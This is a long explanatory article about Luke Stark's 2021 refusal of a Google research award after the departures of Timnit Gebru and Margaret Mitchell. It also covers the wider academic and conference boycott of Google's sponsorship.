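# Luke Stark's refusal of a Google research award in 2021 and the academic boycott of Google

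## Why Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google

In March 2021 Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada who studies the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence (AI), turned down a $60,000 research award from Google. He did so in solidarity with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two computer scientists who had led the company's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020; she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. Other academics responded to the two departures by no longer reviewing Google's papers, attending its events or seeking its money.

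### The Ethical AI team and the Stochastic Parrots paper

Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016. She had noticed that one system she was training would call a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person", and she wanted to work on such faults full-time. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a Wired feature, that Mitchell formed a small research team at Google in late 2017. Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had trained as an electrical engineer and earned a PhD at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Earlier in 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that commercial software for identifying gender from faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate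 on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network of Black researchers, and helped to found the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which meets yearly to discuss the social effects of such systems.

The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and mainly researched the social harms of AI. It also had some influence on products. After one member talked to a Gmail engineer, Google stopped Gmail's suggested replies from using gendered pronouns. With the team's help, Google also limited its face recognition service to public figures and offered it only to media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling such services for almost any use. Academics came to respect the group, but its leaders were less comfortable inside Google. They complained to managers about the treatment of women, and in 2019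 they and two colleagues circulated a document on the subject. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's readiness to confront colleagues was "very far outside the norm".

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the ethics of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google was already using its own model, BERT, in its search engine. Gebru and Bender wrote a paper with five others, which appeared the following March. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used earlier findings, rather than new experiments, to argue against making the models ever larger. It argued that training takes a great deal of energy (it cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one procedure, against about five tonnes a year for an average person),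 and that the people whom climate change hurts first are the least likely to benefit from the models. It also argued that text scraped from the internet overrepresents the views of those who already have power, that nobody can properly document a collection that size, and that work on scale draws effort away from research into language understanding. Finally, it warned that readers tend to find meaning in any fluent text, while a language model strings together bits of language according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", and is in that sense a "stochastic parrot". The paper urged researchers to weigh the costs before building a model and to collect only as much data as they could document. One academic who saw the submitted version described it to Simonite as "middle of the road".

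### Gebru's departure

Google's researchers must get internal approval for a paper before submitting it. Gebru sent this one for review on 7 October 2020 and received approval shortly after midnight. When she described the project to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

In late November Megan Kacholia, the vice president above Gebru's manager, called her to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper, or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls that Kacholia was vague about the objections and said only that product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had instructions to read her a document listing the paper's supposed flaws but not to send it to her. According to her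 recollection and her notes from the time, the complaint was that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems described. She spent the holiday writing a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper. On the following Monday Kacholia emailed to ask her to confirm that she would either retract the paper or remove Google's name from it.

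Gebru sent two emails the next day, 1 December. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. In it, Gebru described the order to retract, called it a way of "silencing marginalized voices", and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. She suggested that they think about pressure from outside the company instead.

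On the evening of 2 December, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia, who rejected the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Kacholia added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

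Dean gave the company's version to staff the next morning, in an email that Platformer also printed. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said she would otherwise leave on a date to be agreed. He called this a resignation, which the company would "accept and respect". Gebru replied in tweets, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, that she had asked for "simple conditions" and planned to respond after her holiday. If Google could not meet them, she wrote, "then I can work on a last date". She later told NPR that her team had coined the word "resignated" for what had happened to her.

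Both sides agree that Gebru offered to leave, that her offer depended on Google's answer, and that the date was still to be settled. They disagree about whether an employer that refuses the conditions and ends the job at once has accepted a resignation or dismissed someone. Her offer gives Google's account some support. But Kacholia's email supports Gebru's, because Kacholia brought the date forward and gave Gebru's conduct as a reason, which she would hardly have needed to do if the resignation had been enough.

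Google and Gebru's team also disagreed about the paper's review. Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for such a review and had received this paper a day before the deadline. Members of Gebru's team answered that the policy was flexible in practice, and produced data showing that most approvals came just before a deadline. Oman Observer's *Top AI researcher says Google fired her; company denies it* (2020), a Reuters story, reports that Dean told staff the authors had submitted the paper without Google's permission. Dean's email itself was milder, conceding that the paper "was approved for submission" but objecting that this happened before the reviewers had given their feedback.

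Dean's complaint about quality was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", in particular newer work on making large models more efficient and on reducing their bias. The published version cites work on efficiency, but it was still being revised in January 2021, so it is poor evidence of what Google's reviewers had read. Bender gave an early draft, which is better evidence, to MIT Technology Review. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references, including several to research on shrinking models and measuring bias, and that it argued these efforts had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right about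 the gaps, authors normally fix such gaps in revision, and Gebru had asked for the chance to revise.

Google's motives are still unclear. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Some of her colleagues suspected that the company wanted to protect a technology with commercial promise, and others saw a turf fight with teams closer to its products. Google said it kept the feedback from her because managers feared she would spread it around the company.

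The paper came out under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the acknowledgements, Bender and colleagues stated that it had seven authors and that some had been required by their employer to remove their names. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, Bender (2021) named the missing authors as Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

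### Mitchell's dismissal and the reorganisation

Open letters of protest soon drew thousands of signatures. In December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for how the circumstances of Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at the company, and promised to look into what had happened. He did not say that Google had fired her, and Newser reported that Gebru objected to this omission. Two weeks after she left, the rest of her team sent Pichai a list of demands that included an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote of Kacholia, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Fortune (2020).

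Mitchell, meanwhile, criticised the company on Twitter and began to gather evidence. She believed the sexism and racism she had seen at Google had played a part in Gebru's departure. Sources inside the company told Simonite that she wrote a small program to pull notes from her work email about incidents she regarded as discriminatory. Other reports described a wider search of Google's systems for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. On 20 January 2021 Google said Mitchell had triggered an internal security system and that the company had suspended her.

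Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement reported by Fortune (2021), the company said an investigation had found violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers replied that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". The two sides may well be describing the same files, since notes on workplace incidents kept in a company mailbox are likely to name colleagues. If so, they disagree about whether her reason for copying the files should have counted. The timing also mattered to the academics who later refused to deal with Google, because the team had lost both of its leaders within three months.

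On the same day Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's departure was over. He wrote that he was sorry Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity". The company still maintained that she had resigned. Dean announced that progress on diversity would now count in top executives' performance reviews, that Google would change how it handles some employees' departures, and that researchers would get firmer guidance on the company's goals. A Google source later told Simonite that this guidance meant projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Some researchers already thought the lawyers had too much say. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on another paper about language models, complained in an internal email that lawyers had played down the problems it reported and cut references to Google's own technology.

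That month Google also put its "responsible AI" teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had told Gebru the previous autumn that her paper sounded interesting. The company said that hundreds of its staff still worked in this area and that it would hire more. Bengio, who had managed both women, left for Apple after 14 years at Google. Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face.

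### How Google's money and standing reach academics

Over 15 years, Google had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants to people outside the company, a spokesperson said in KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN story of March 2021. Many companies support professors through unrestricted gifts, which go to a university for a professor's research without a contract for specified results. Stark declined a gift of this type from the Research Scholar Program, which Google introduced in 2020 for professors early in their careers. Saei (2021), in *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients*, counted 77 awards in the first year. Saei, who managed the program, wrote that its purpose was to develop collaborations with new professors and encourage long-term relationships with universities. A professor who objected to such a relationship therefore had a reason to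 refuse the gift, even though it came without conditions. Google also pays fellowships to doctoral students, few of whom have other money to fall back on.

Google also sponsors conferences, which matter more in AI than in most sciences because researchers publish much of their best work there. In 2020, Google and other companies owned by its parent, Alphabet, were among the $20,000 and $10,000 sponsors of two of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and some of their employees sat on the organising committees. These are small sums for Google, and in return a sponsor gets public acknowledgment and a presence among people it may want to hire. Google also sponsored FAccT and groups that support researchers from minorities, such as Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP. In May 2021, Widening NLP's organisers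 wrote of their concerns about continuing the relationship (Widening NLP, 2021). The company also ran its own research workshops, some by invitation only, where academics could meet its scientists.

Google relied on outside academics to get its research published. Conferences choose papers on the advice of other researchers, who review the submissions without pay, and Google contributed more papers to AI research conferences than any other institution in the world, according to an analysis that VentureBeat (2020) cited. Even academics who had never received anything from Google could decline to review its papers.

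## How and why Luke Stark declined the award

Google opened the first round of its Research Scholar Program in November 2020, the same month Kacholia told Gebru to retract the Stochastic Parrots paper. Stark applied late that month. The deadline was 2 December, the day Gebru's employment ended.

### The Research Scholar Program

The program's awards paid up to $60,000 towards a year's research. Ogar (2020) listed the terms of the first round in *Google Research Scholar Program 2021 for Early-career Professors (up to $60,000 USD)*. Applicants had to be professors at a university or other degree-granting institution and to have received their PhD within the past seven years, though Google made exceptions for people who had taken leave or worked in industry. They could apply once per round and up to three times in all. They had to file their proposal under one of 20 areas of computing, which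 included quantum computing, machine translation and human-computer interaction but not the ethics of AI.

Google chose the winners through an internal review and promised an answer within four months. Google's later page *Research Scholar Program* describes the 2023 review, and some of its details may not have applied in 2020. Engineers were among the reviewers, and they scored each proposal against a rubric. Google welcomed social science about technology's effects on people. It based the size of an award on student tuition in the recipient's region, allowed each professor only one award, and paired recipients with a sponsor on its staff.

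The $60,000 award was an unrestricted gift, which the university was not supposed to spend on overheads. Google says in its instructions for a separate set of awards that such gifts carry no legal requirements once the company has selected a project, and that even a researcher's plan for sharing data is only a statement of current intentions. Stark could therefore have taken the money and published conclusions that Google disliked.

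### Stark's research on emotion-detecting AI

Stark is a media scholar rather than a computer scientist. According to his profile at Western University, he has two degrees in history from the University of Toronto and a 2016 PhD in media, culture and communication from New York University. Before he applied to Google, he had also been a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, in a group that studied fairness and ethics in AI, so he was evidently willing to do research inside a large technology company.

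Much of his work is about emotion AI, software meant to infer what people feel from outward signs. In March 2021, the month of Google's offer, he and Jesse Hoey published a paper on its ethics at FAccT, the conference where the Stochastic Parrots paper also appeared. According to Alexandrine Royer's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stark and Hoey compared theories of emotion from philosophy and psychology with the data that developers use as a proxy for emotion. Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and computer scientists often treat emotion and affect as interchangeable because of technical constraints.

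Stark put the objection more bluntly in a short essay in *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (Brandusescu and Reia, 2022), arguing that developers of emotion AI present partial data about people's looks or behavior as objective evidence of what they feel. He called such data "poor proxies" because they cannot capture a person's capacity to reflect on a feeling and change it. *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) went further and urged lawmakers to prohibit, in places open to the public, AI that revives physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance.

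He was already speaking publicly about this while Google was considering his proposal. FIMS News' *Luke Stark discusses the implications of AI that can detect emotions* (2021) records that he appeared on CBC radio on 16 February, three weeks before the offer.

Stark proposed to study how companies were rolling out emotion AI. Because the project would examine the technology industry's conduct, Stark had more reason than most applicants to care how Google treated research that criticised its business. But Stark did not give this as a reason for refusing, and Google had after all picked the proposal.

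### From the application to the refusal

Stark told CNN, in an article carried by KTVZ, that he had applied because he thought Google was building "a really strong, potentially industry-leading ethical AI team". By the time Google answered, both of the team's leaders, Gebru and Mitchell, had gone. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules.

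Google's congratulatory note arrived on Wednesday 10 March 2021, 19 days after Mitchell's dismissal. "My first thought was, 'I have to turn it down'," Stark said. Before replying, he talked to colleagues, who told him they would support either decision. He sent his answer the following Friday.

In the email, which CNN saw, Stark thanked Google for its "vote of confidence" in his research but declined the award "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", the rest of their team and others who had been treated similarly. He left open the possibility of working with Google Research once its leaders had reflected on their decision, addressed the harm they had caused, and committed themselves "in word and deed" to critical research and to products that support equity and justice.

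These conditions were looser than the demands that Gebru's former team had sent to Pichai in December. The team had asked for her reinstatement and for a change in who managed them, and anyone could have checked whether Google had complied. Stark asked for neither, and he set no date or test by which Google could show that it had reflected enough. His email described what he thought a trustworthy research partner would do and left him to judge whether Google had become one. He evidently did not think it had yet, although Dean had already apologised for the lack of sensitivity and announced new diversity measures on 19 February, three weeks before Stark wrote.

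Stark then announced his decision on Twitter. He explained that he could afford to decline because his department had enough money and the award would have been extra. Many people could not turn down such funding from Google or other companies. "All we can do is what we can reasonably do," he wrote, adding that he felt able to do this. He did not present refusal as a duty for everyone. A professor whose students depended on Google's money would have faced a harder choice and, by Stark's reasoning, could have accepted the award without wronging anyone.

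Gebru told CNN that she appreciated the gesture and called it "a pretty huge deal" for someone to decline Google's sponsorship, especially early in a career. Stark was then in his first academic year at Western. His department could do without the money, but an outside award helps a new professor hire students and show that other people value the work.

### Was he the first to refuse?

A Google spokesperson told CNN that Stark was the first person in 15 years, and more than 6,500 grants, to turn one down. The claim is plausible, since people rarely apply for money they intend to refuse, but CNN's article gives no other evidence for it.

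It is also narrower than it may sound, because it covers only people who declined a grant Google had offered them. It leaves out academics who never applied because they objected to the company, and those who had taken a grant before but decided not to seek more, such as the computer scientist Vijay Chidambaram. It also might not cover an offer made outside Google's grant programs.

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, may be one such case. *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* (Vanian, 2017) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on Google's payments to academics who wrote about public policy. According to that report, Crane declined Google's money for a paper that argued against antitrust regulation of internet search engines. "It does get in the way of objective academic research," he said of such money. The analysis behind the report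 came from the Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group. Google called the analysis "highly misleading" and said that it requires the academics it funds to disclose the funding.

Crane's refusal came at least three and a half years before Stark's and falls within the 15 years the spokesperson cited. If Google formally offered him a grant, the claim about Stark is wrong. But Vanian's account does not show that it did, and money for a single paper on a subject that mattered to Google may not have been recorded as an academic grant. Stark was not the first professor to refuse Google's money, but the safest reading is that he was the first person known to have declined an award from one of its research programs.

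The two men also refused for different reasons. Crane worried about his own objectivity. He was arguing for a policy that suited Google, and readers could have discounted the argument if Google had paid for it. Stark objected to how Google had treated other people, and that objection would have applied whatever his research subject. He did not suggest that a gift would bias his findings.

Other researchers who had applied in the same round took the money. Saei announced the 77 awards, shared among 86 researchers at more than 50 universities, on 7 April 2021, and Stark's name was not on the list. Several of the winners studied subjects close to the Ethical AI team's. For example, Golnoosh Farnadi of the University of Montreal received an award for work on algorithmic fairness, and Derry Tanti Wijaya and Anietie Andy received one for a study of how racial biases change over time. Their acceptance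 shows that Stark's view of what solidarity required was a minority one, even among people who study bias, but it does not show that they sided with Google. Some may have needed the funds, and others may have thought that taking them implied nothing about the dispute.

### Objections to the refusal

The most common complaint was that Stark had treated a donor badly. The technology news site Slashdot summarised CNN's article in *Why a Young Professor Turned Down a $60,000 Research Grant From Google*. One reader commented that Stark had asked for the money and then, when Google generously agreed, used the occasion to insult the company in public. Another replied that Stark had applied before Gebru left. This reader argued that applying for a grant is a kind of endorsement, and that someone who can no longer endorse the funder should turn the grant down.

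The dates support the second reader. Gebru's dispute with her managers was still private in late November, so Stark could not have applied with a refusal in mind. But he had more than three months to withdraw. Withdrawing in December would have spared Google the embarrassment and its reviewers the work. It would also have been a much weaker protest, because withdrawing an application that might have failed anyway involves no sacrifice and attracts little notice. It is fair to say that he chose to embarrass Google, although his email was courteous, and whether that was wrong depends on whether Google deserved it.

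Other readers thought the gesture too small to matter. One said that $60,000 was not a lot of money, especially for Google, and another said that Stark was giving up nothing because he already had funding. CNN agreed that the money mattered little to Google. Even if every award in the first round had been for the full $60,000, the program would have cost about $4.6 million.

By refusing the award, Stark withheld his name from Google. He was not trying to deprive the company of money, and his refusal left it with $60,000 more. Google benefits from listing new professors among its scholars, and a scholar of AI ethics was especially useful to it in March 2021, when researchers outside the company had begun to doubt its work in that field. Losing one name out of 87 was still a slight loss, but people noticed it because Stark made his refusal public and the press covered it.

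Another comment on Slashdot, that plenty of other people would be next in line for the funding, is harder to answer. Google has not said what it did with the money. If it funded the next proposal on its list, the refusal replaced one recipient with another, and the only study it delayed was one that might have criticised the industry.

Some academics doubted that refusing Google in particular made sense. An anonymous AI professor at an American university, who had taken research money from Google, told James Vincent of The Verge that they could not find a "coherent moral or ethical position" that allowed money from the US Department of Defense but not from Google. Low (2021) reposted Vincent's article as *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?* Another anonymous researcher recalled that Microsoft had abruptly shut a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014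 and dismissed more than 50 computer scientists.

Stark did not claim to accept only clean money, a claim this argument would strongly challenge. When Google offered him the award, he was responding to a particular thing the company had done to colleagues in his own field, and he said what would change his mind. People often boycott a company over one grievance without comparing it with every other possible funder. The professor's point does show, however, that Stark's refusal gives other academics no general rule about whose money to take.

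### The project and the program since 2021

In December 2021, nine months after Stark refused Google's award, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a Canadian public funder, gave him a grant for a project called "The Political Economy of Emotion AI". Yin (2021), in *Can machines really read our emotions?*, reported that Stark would study systems that analyse emotions and develop a framework for their design and use. This is close to what he had proposed to Google, though Yin does not say whether it was the same project. In 2024 he also became a CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar, a two-year appointment that came with $100,000, according to Elshorafa (2024). Refusing Google does not seem to have harmed his career, but he had the advantage of working in a country with public money for this kind of research.

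The Research Scholar Program seems to have ended. It was still taking applications in January 2025, according to a notice that MacFie, in *Google Research Scholar Program*, passed on to a mailing list of internet researchers. That August, Gardner (2025), in *Beyond the Research Scholar program*, announced $4.7 million for 87 more researchers and wrote that Google's focus was moving from individual professors to "the entire research ecosystem". She wrote that the program had spent nearly $23 million on 400 projects over five years, or roughly $57,000 each. According to the grant directory Granted AI, the program's old web address now leads only to a list of past recipients. Google still holds an open call for professors, the Google Academic Research Awards, but Ogar (2026), in *Google Academic Research Awards 2026 (up to $100k)*, reports that this year's topics are all in quantum computing.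 Stark, who received his PhD in 2016, would normally have lost his eligibility for the old program after 2023 anyway.

Stark has made no known later statement on whether academics should take companies' money, or on whether Google has met his conditions. His university profile still describes the refusal as a protest against Google's "unfair treatment of its AI ethics research team". He told Elshorafa in 2024 that he was worried about how few corporations design AI systems. In Lowey (2025), *Exploring the impacts of AI on people’s lives*, he raised a similar concern about AI therapy tools and praised the Canadian government's relatively stable support for researchers. He did not mention the Google award in either interview. His 2024 CV lists a 2023 article, "Breaking Up (with) AI Ethics", which may be relevant.

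## Other academics and groups that refused to work with Google

Stark may have been the first person to turn down one of Google's research grants, but some computer scientists had already started declining to review the company's papers in December 2020, within days of Gebru's departure. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

### Reviewers and the December petition

VentureBeat reported on 7 December that these reviewers, some of them leading figures in machine learning, would not review Google's AI research until the company changed its position on Gebru. It did not name them or say how many there were. Reviewing is unpaid, so they lost no money by refusing, and their refusal may have had little effect on Google. A conference can send a paper to another reviewer, and many AI conferences hide authors' names, so reviewers may not know that a paper comes from Google.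 Any delay would also have hurt Google's researchers, many of whom supported Gebru.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) was just starting, and its general chair, Hugo Larochelle, led a Google Brain team in Montreal. He praised Gebru's past work but did not answer VentureBeat's question about corporate influence on academic research.

Far more people signed a petition that Google Walkout, a group of employees formed around a 2018 protest, published the day after Gebru's job ended. The petition condemned "unprecedented research censorship". According to Fortune (2020), the group called on Dean and the others who had rejected the Stochastic Parrots paper to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had reviewed it. The group also wanted a public account of what had happened and an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". Google declined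 to comment on the petition, Fortune reported.

By 7 December, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 other people had signed. By late March 2021 the totals were nearly 2,700 and over 4,300, according to the CNN article on KTVZ. The signatories were making demands of Google, and an academic could sign and still accept its money, so the totals show how widely people objected to Google's conduct but give little indication of how many were ready to boycott it.

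Some people also wanted their universities to take a position. *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru*, published in The Stanford Daily, noted that Google helped fund AI work at Stanford and asked the university to side with Gebru publicly.

### The Google Walkout letter of March 2021

On 8 March 2021, two days before Google offered Stark his award, Google Walkout published a letter asking people outside the company to act. According to Inside Higher Ed, the group wanted universities to commit publicly to taking no more of Google's money until the company accepted standards of research integrity that outsiders would check and enforce. It also wanted conferences to:

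- decline sponsorship from companies that retaliate against researchers
- require organisations to submit their policies for approving publications along with their papers
- refuse to review papers edited by "lawyers or similar corporate representatives"

The group also asked American lawmakers to protect whistleblowers at technology companies, VentureBeat reported. A week earlier, a national commission on AI chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had also recommended protecting workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

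Nicholas Carlini's complaint about lawyers' edits to a paper on extracting training data from language models had become public in late February, and it probably influenced the demand about lawyers. BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters story, lists some of the edits. The lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and they had the authors delete a finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had edited it thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately.

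A conference that followed Google Walkout's advice would have refused to review that paper, punishing its authors for edits that Carlini, at least, had opposed. The rule might still have helped researchers like him, since they could have warned the lawyers that any edits would keep a paper out of the conference. But reviewers would have had to trust companies to admit that a lawyer was involved, and company lawyers also check papers for ordinary reasons, such as protecting a patent.

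Few institutions did what the group asked. FAccT had paused Google's sponsorship before the letter came out. John Langford, the president of the International Conference on Machine Learning, told CNN that Google could still sponsor the 2021 meeting, although the organisers were discussing how future sponsorship policy might encourage good practice. Mary Ellen Perry, the executive director of NeurIPS, said only that the conference would judge requests against that year's guidelines.

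No university seems to have made the public commitment on funding. Google Walkout had complained that too many universities were "inextricably tied" to technology companies' money and that many professors held joint appointments at Google. Between 2004 and 2018, Google also hired more tenured and tenure-track professors from American universities than any other company did, according to a report by the investment firm Air Street Capital that VentureBeat had cited in December. A university that cut its ties would therefore have disadvantaged many of its own staff, whether or not they agreed with the boycott.

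### Academics who stayed away or stopped seeking money

In January, Google invited Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics researcher at Cornell University, to its online Machine Learning and Robot Safety Workshop. She grew more reluctant to attend as the date approached. In March, she and Scott Niekum, of the University of Texas at Austin, announced on Twitter that they would not attend.

Kress-Gazit told CNN that the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell had been "a real fiasco" and that nobody had apologised to them. "I don't want to interact with companies that behave that way toward top researchers," she said. Pichai and Dean had expressed regret by then, but only in messages to Google's staff, and neither had conceded that Google was wrong to part with the two women.

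She and Niekum gave up a chance to talk to Google's scientists and the other guests. This was a fairly small sacrifice, since the event was online and neither of them was turning down research money, but it was still a public snub from people Google had invited.

Vijay Chidambaram, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had received $30,000 from Google for a research project in 2018. He later said he could not "in good conscience" accept money from a company that treated its employees this way, and that he would not seek more until it changed. Chidambaram studies data storage, so the dispute about language models had little bearing on his own work. A promise to publish more research on AI ethics would not have addressed his objection.

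His sacrifice is harder to measure than Stark's because nobody knows whether he would have applied again or whether Google would have accepted his application. Others may have stopped applying without telling anyone.

### The three groups that ended Google's sponsorship

Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced in a joint statement on 10 May that they would end their sponsorship relationship with Google. None of the three had rejected a corporate sponsor before, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). Google had given $20,000 to Queer in AI and $15,000 to Widening NLP in the past year, according to Wired figures cited in the same article. The amount that Black in AI gave up is unclear.

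The organisers condemned Google for dismissing Gebru and Mitchell and wrote that the company had set "a dangerous precedent" for research and advocacy. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its rules.

They also had a third case in mind, that of April Christina Curley, a Black woman who had joined Google in 2014 as a diversity recruiter. Hahne (2020), in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, summarised the account Curley posted on Twitter in December 2020, three months after she left. She said Google had repeatedly denied her promotions and cut her pay, and that a manager had called her Baltimore accent a disability. By her account, the company fired her because it was tired of her complaints about racism.

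Curley's story had already led HBCU 20x20, a network that helps students and graduates of historically Black colleges find jobs and internships, to end its partnership with Google in December 2020 and advise people not to work there. Her case had nothing to do with research papers, so by including it, the three groups widened the complaint from academic freedom to how Google treated Black employees in general.

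They asked for more than Stark had. They wanted Google to allow research critical of its products, and to start by making the changes that Google Walkout had demanded. They also expected it to hire a more diverse staff and to respect Indigenous and minority communities' control of their data. They offered to meet Google's leaders as a first step, though it is unclear whether they met.

Queer in AI had another grievance, which the joint statement left out. Arjun Subramonian, one of its core organisers, explained it in an interview, The Good Robot's *Queer Approaches to AI and Computing with Arjun Subramonian*. Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic work, continued to list some trans authors under their former names. Queer in AI wanted authors to be able to correct their own entries. Google proposed that they first ask their publishers to make the change, which Subramonian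 said was slow and exposed them to harm. So even an apology to Gebru and Mitchell might not have been enough to persuade the group to work with Google again.

Queer in AI's financial loss is the easiest to assess because the group has published its accounts. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of the organisation, puts the cost of dropping Google at $20,000 a year. This was less than a fifth of what the group raised in 2020, but about half of what it spent in 2022 on helping queer applicants with graduate school fees. The group coped well at first: it raised more in 2021 than in 2020, thanks partly to over $33,000 in donations and to new sponsors such as Intel, and its spending roughly tripled.

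Google also lost the benefits of sponsorship. Queer in AI gives its corporate sponsors a recruiting booth at events, a short speaking slot and the CVs of members who agree to share them.

But the group continued to take $20,000 a year in 2021 and 2022 from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. This did not break the promise in the joint statement, which concerned only Google, but Alphabet was still paying half of what its two companies had paid in 2020. The case study acknowledges that much of the group's funding comes from large technology companies that it considers complicit in oppression, and that many of its members are students or early in their careers and can give little themselves.

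Campaigners using the name "AnitaB and GHC community" started a petition asking AnitaB.org, a foundation for women in computing, to end its sponsorship relationship with Google. They cited the three groups as an example and gathered 469 supporters. It is unclear how the foundation responded.

It is also unclear whether any of the three groups later went back to Google. Queer in AI's accounts show no money from the company in 2021 or 2022. NeurIPS's *Google Talk* (2025), a conference programme entry, lists a Google panel at a workshop that Queer in AI shared with Women in ML and LatinX in AI. Google may have sponsored that workshop, since sponsors often receive speaking slots, but its arrangement could have been with either of the other two groups. Black in AI still had corporate sponsors in 2025 and credited them with helping to send more than 600 researchers to NeurIPS over the years. Its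 *BAI’s NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) announced a pause in its workshop and travel grants that year, but the pause is not evidence for or against a return to Google.

### Google's response

Google made its main promises before most of these refusals. It held a staff meeting on 19 February 2021, the day it dismissed Mitchell, and Reuters obtained a recording. Maggie Johnson, the chief operating officer of Google Research, said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through the review. She said the company would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting.

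Dean admitted that the company's review of papers on "sensitive topics", which covered dozens of subjects, "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google needed to accept the discomfort of self-critical research. Johnson also announced that consultants would assess racial equity in the AI organisation and predicted that some of their recommendations would be hard to carry out, BusinessLive reported.

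One employee brought up outside researchers who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". Dean replied that the way to regain trust was "to continue to publish cutting-edge work", including on responsible AI.

His answer was reasonable for readers who doubted the quality of Google's research, but the dispute had raised doubts about what the company allowed its researchers to publish. More papers could not settle those doubts, because readers cannot see what a company's managers and lawyers have removed or blocked. The new questionnaire addressed the complaint more directly, and clearer rules might have spared other authors the treatment that Gebru described. However, Google would still write and apply the rules itself, whereas Google Walkout later asked for standards that outsiders would enforce. Better rules for papers also would not have satisfied Kress-Gazit and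 Chidambaram, who objected to how the company had treated the researchers themselves.

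## How the FAccT conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and what followed

Google had sponsored FAccT every year since the conference began in 2018. In late February 2021, shortly before that year's online meeting, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the program committee, announced on Twitter that the conference was pausing Google's sponsorship. Google had dismissed Mitchell a week earlier, saying she had broken its rules. Gebru had left in December; she said she was fired, while Google said she resigned.

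### The 2021 pause

FAccT's small Executive Committee made the decision. Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that the committee thought Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's Strategic Plan, which aims in part to keep FAccT independent of any funder. Ekstrand did not mention Gebru or Mitchell in his explanation, but the timing leaves little doubt about the cause. The decision came after days of questions about whether FAccT would keep Google as a sponsor.

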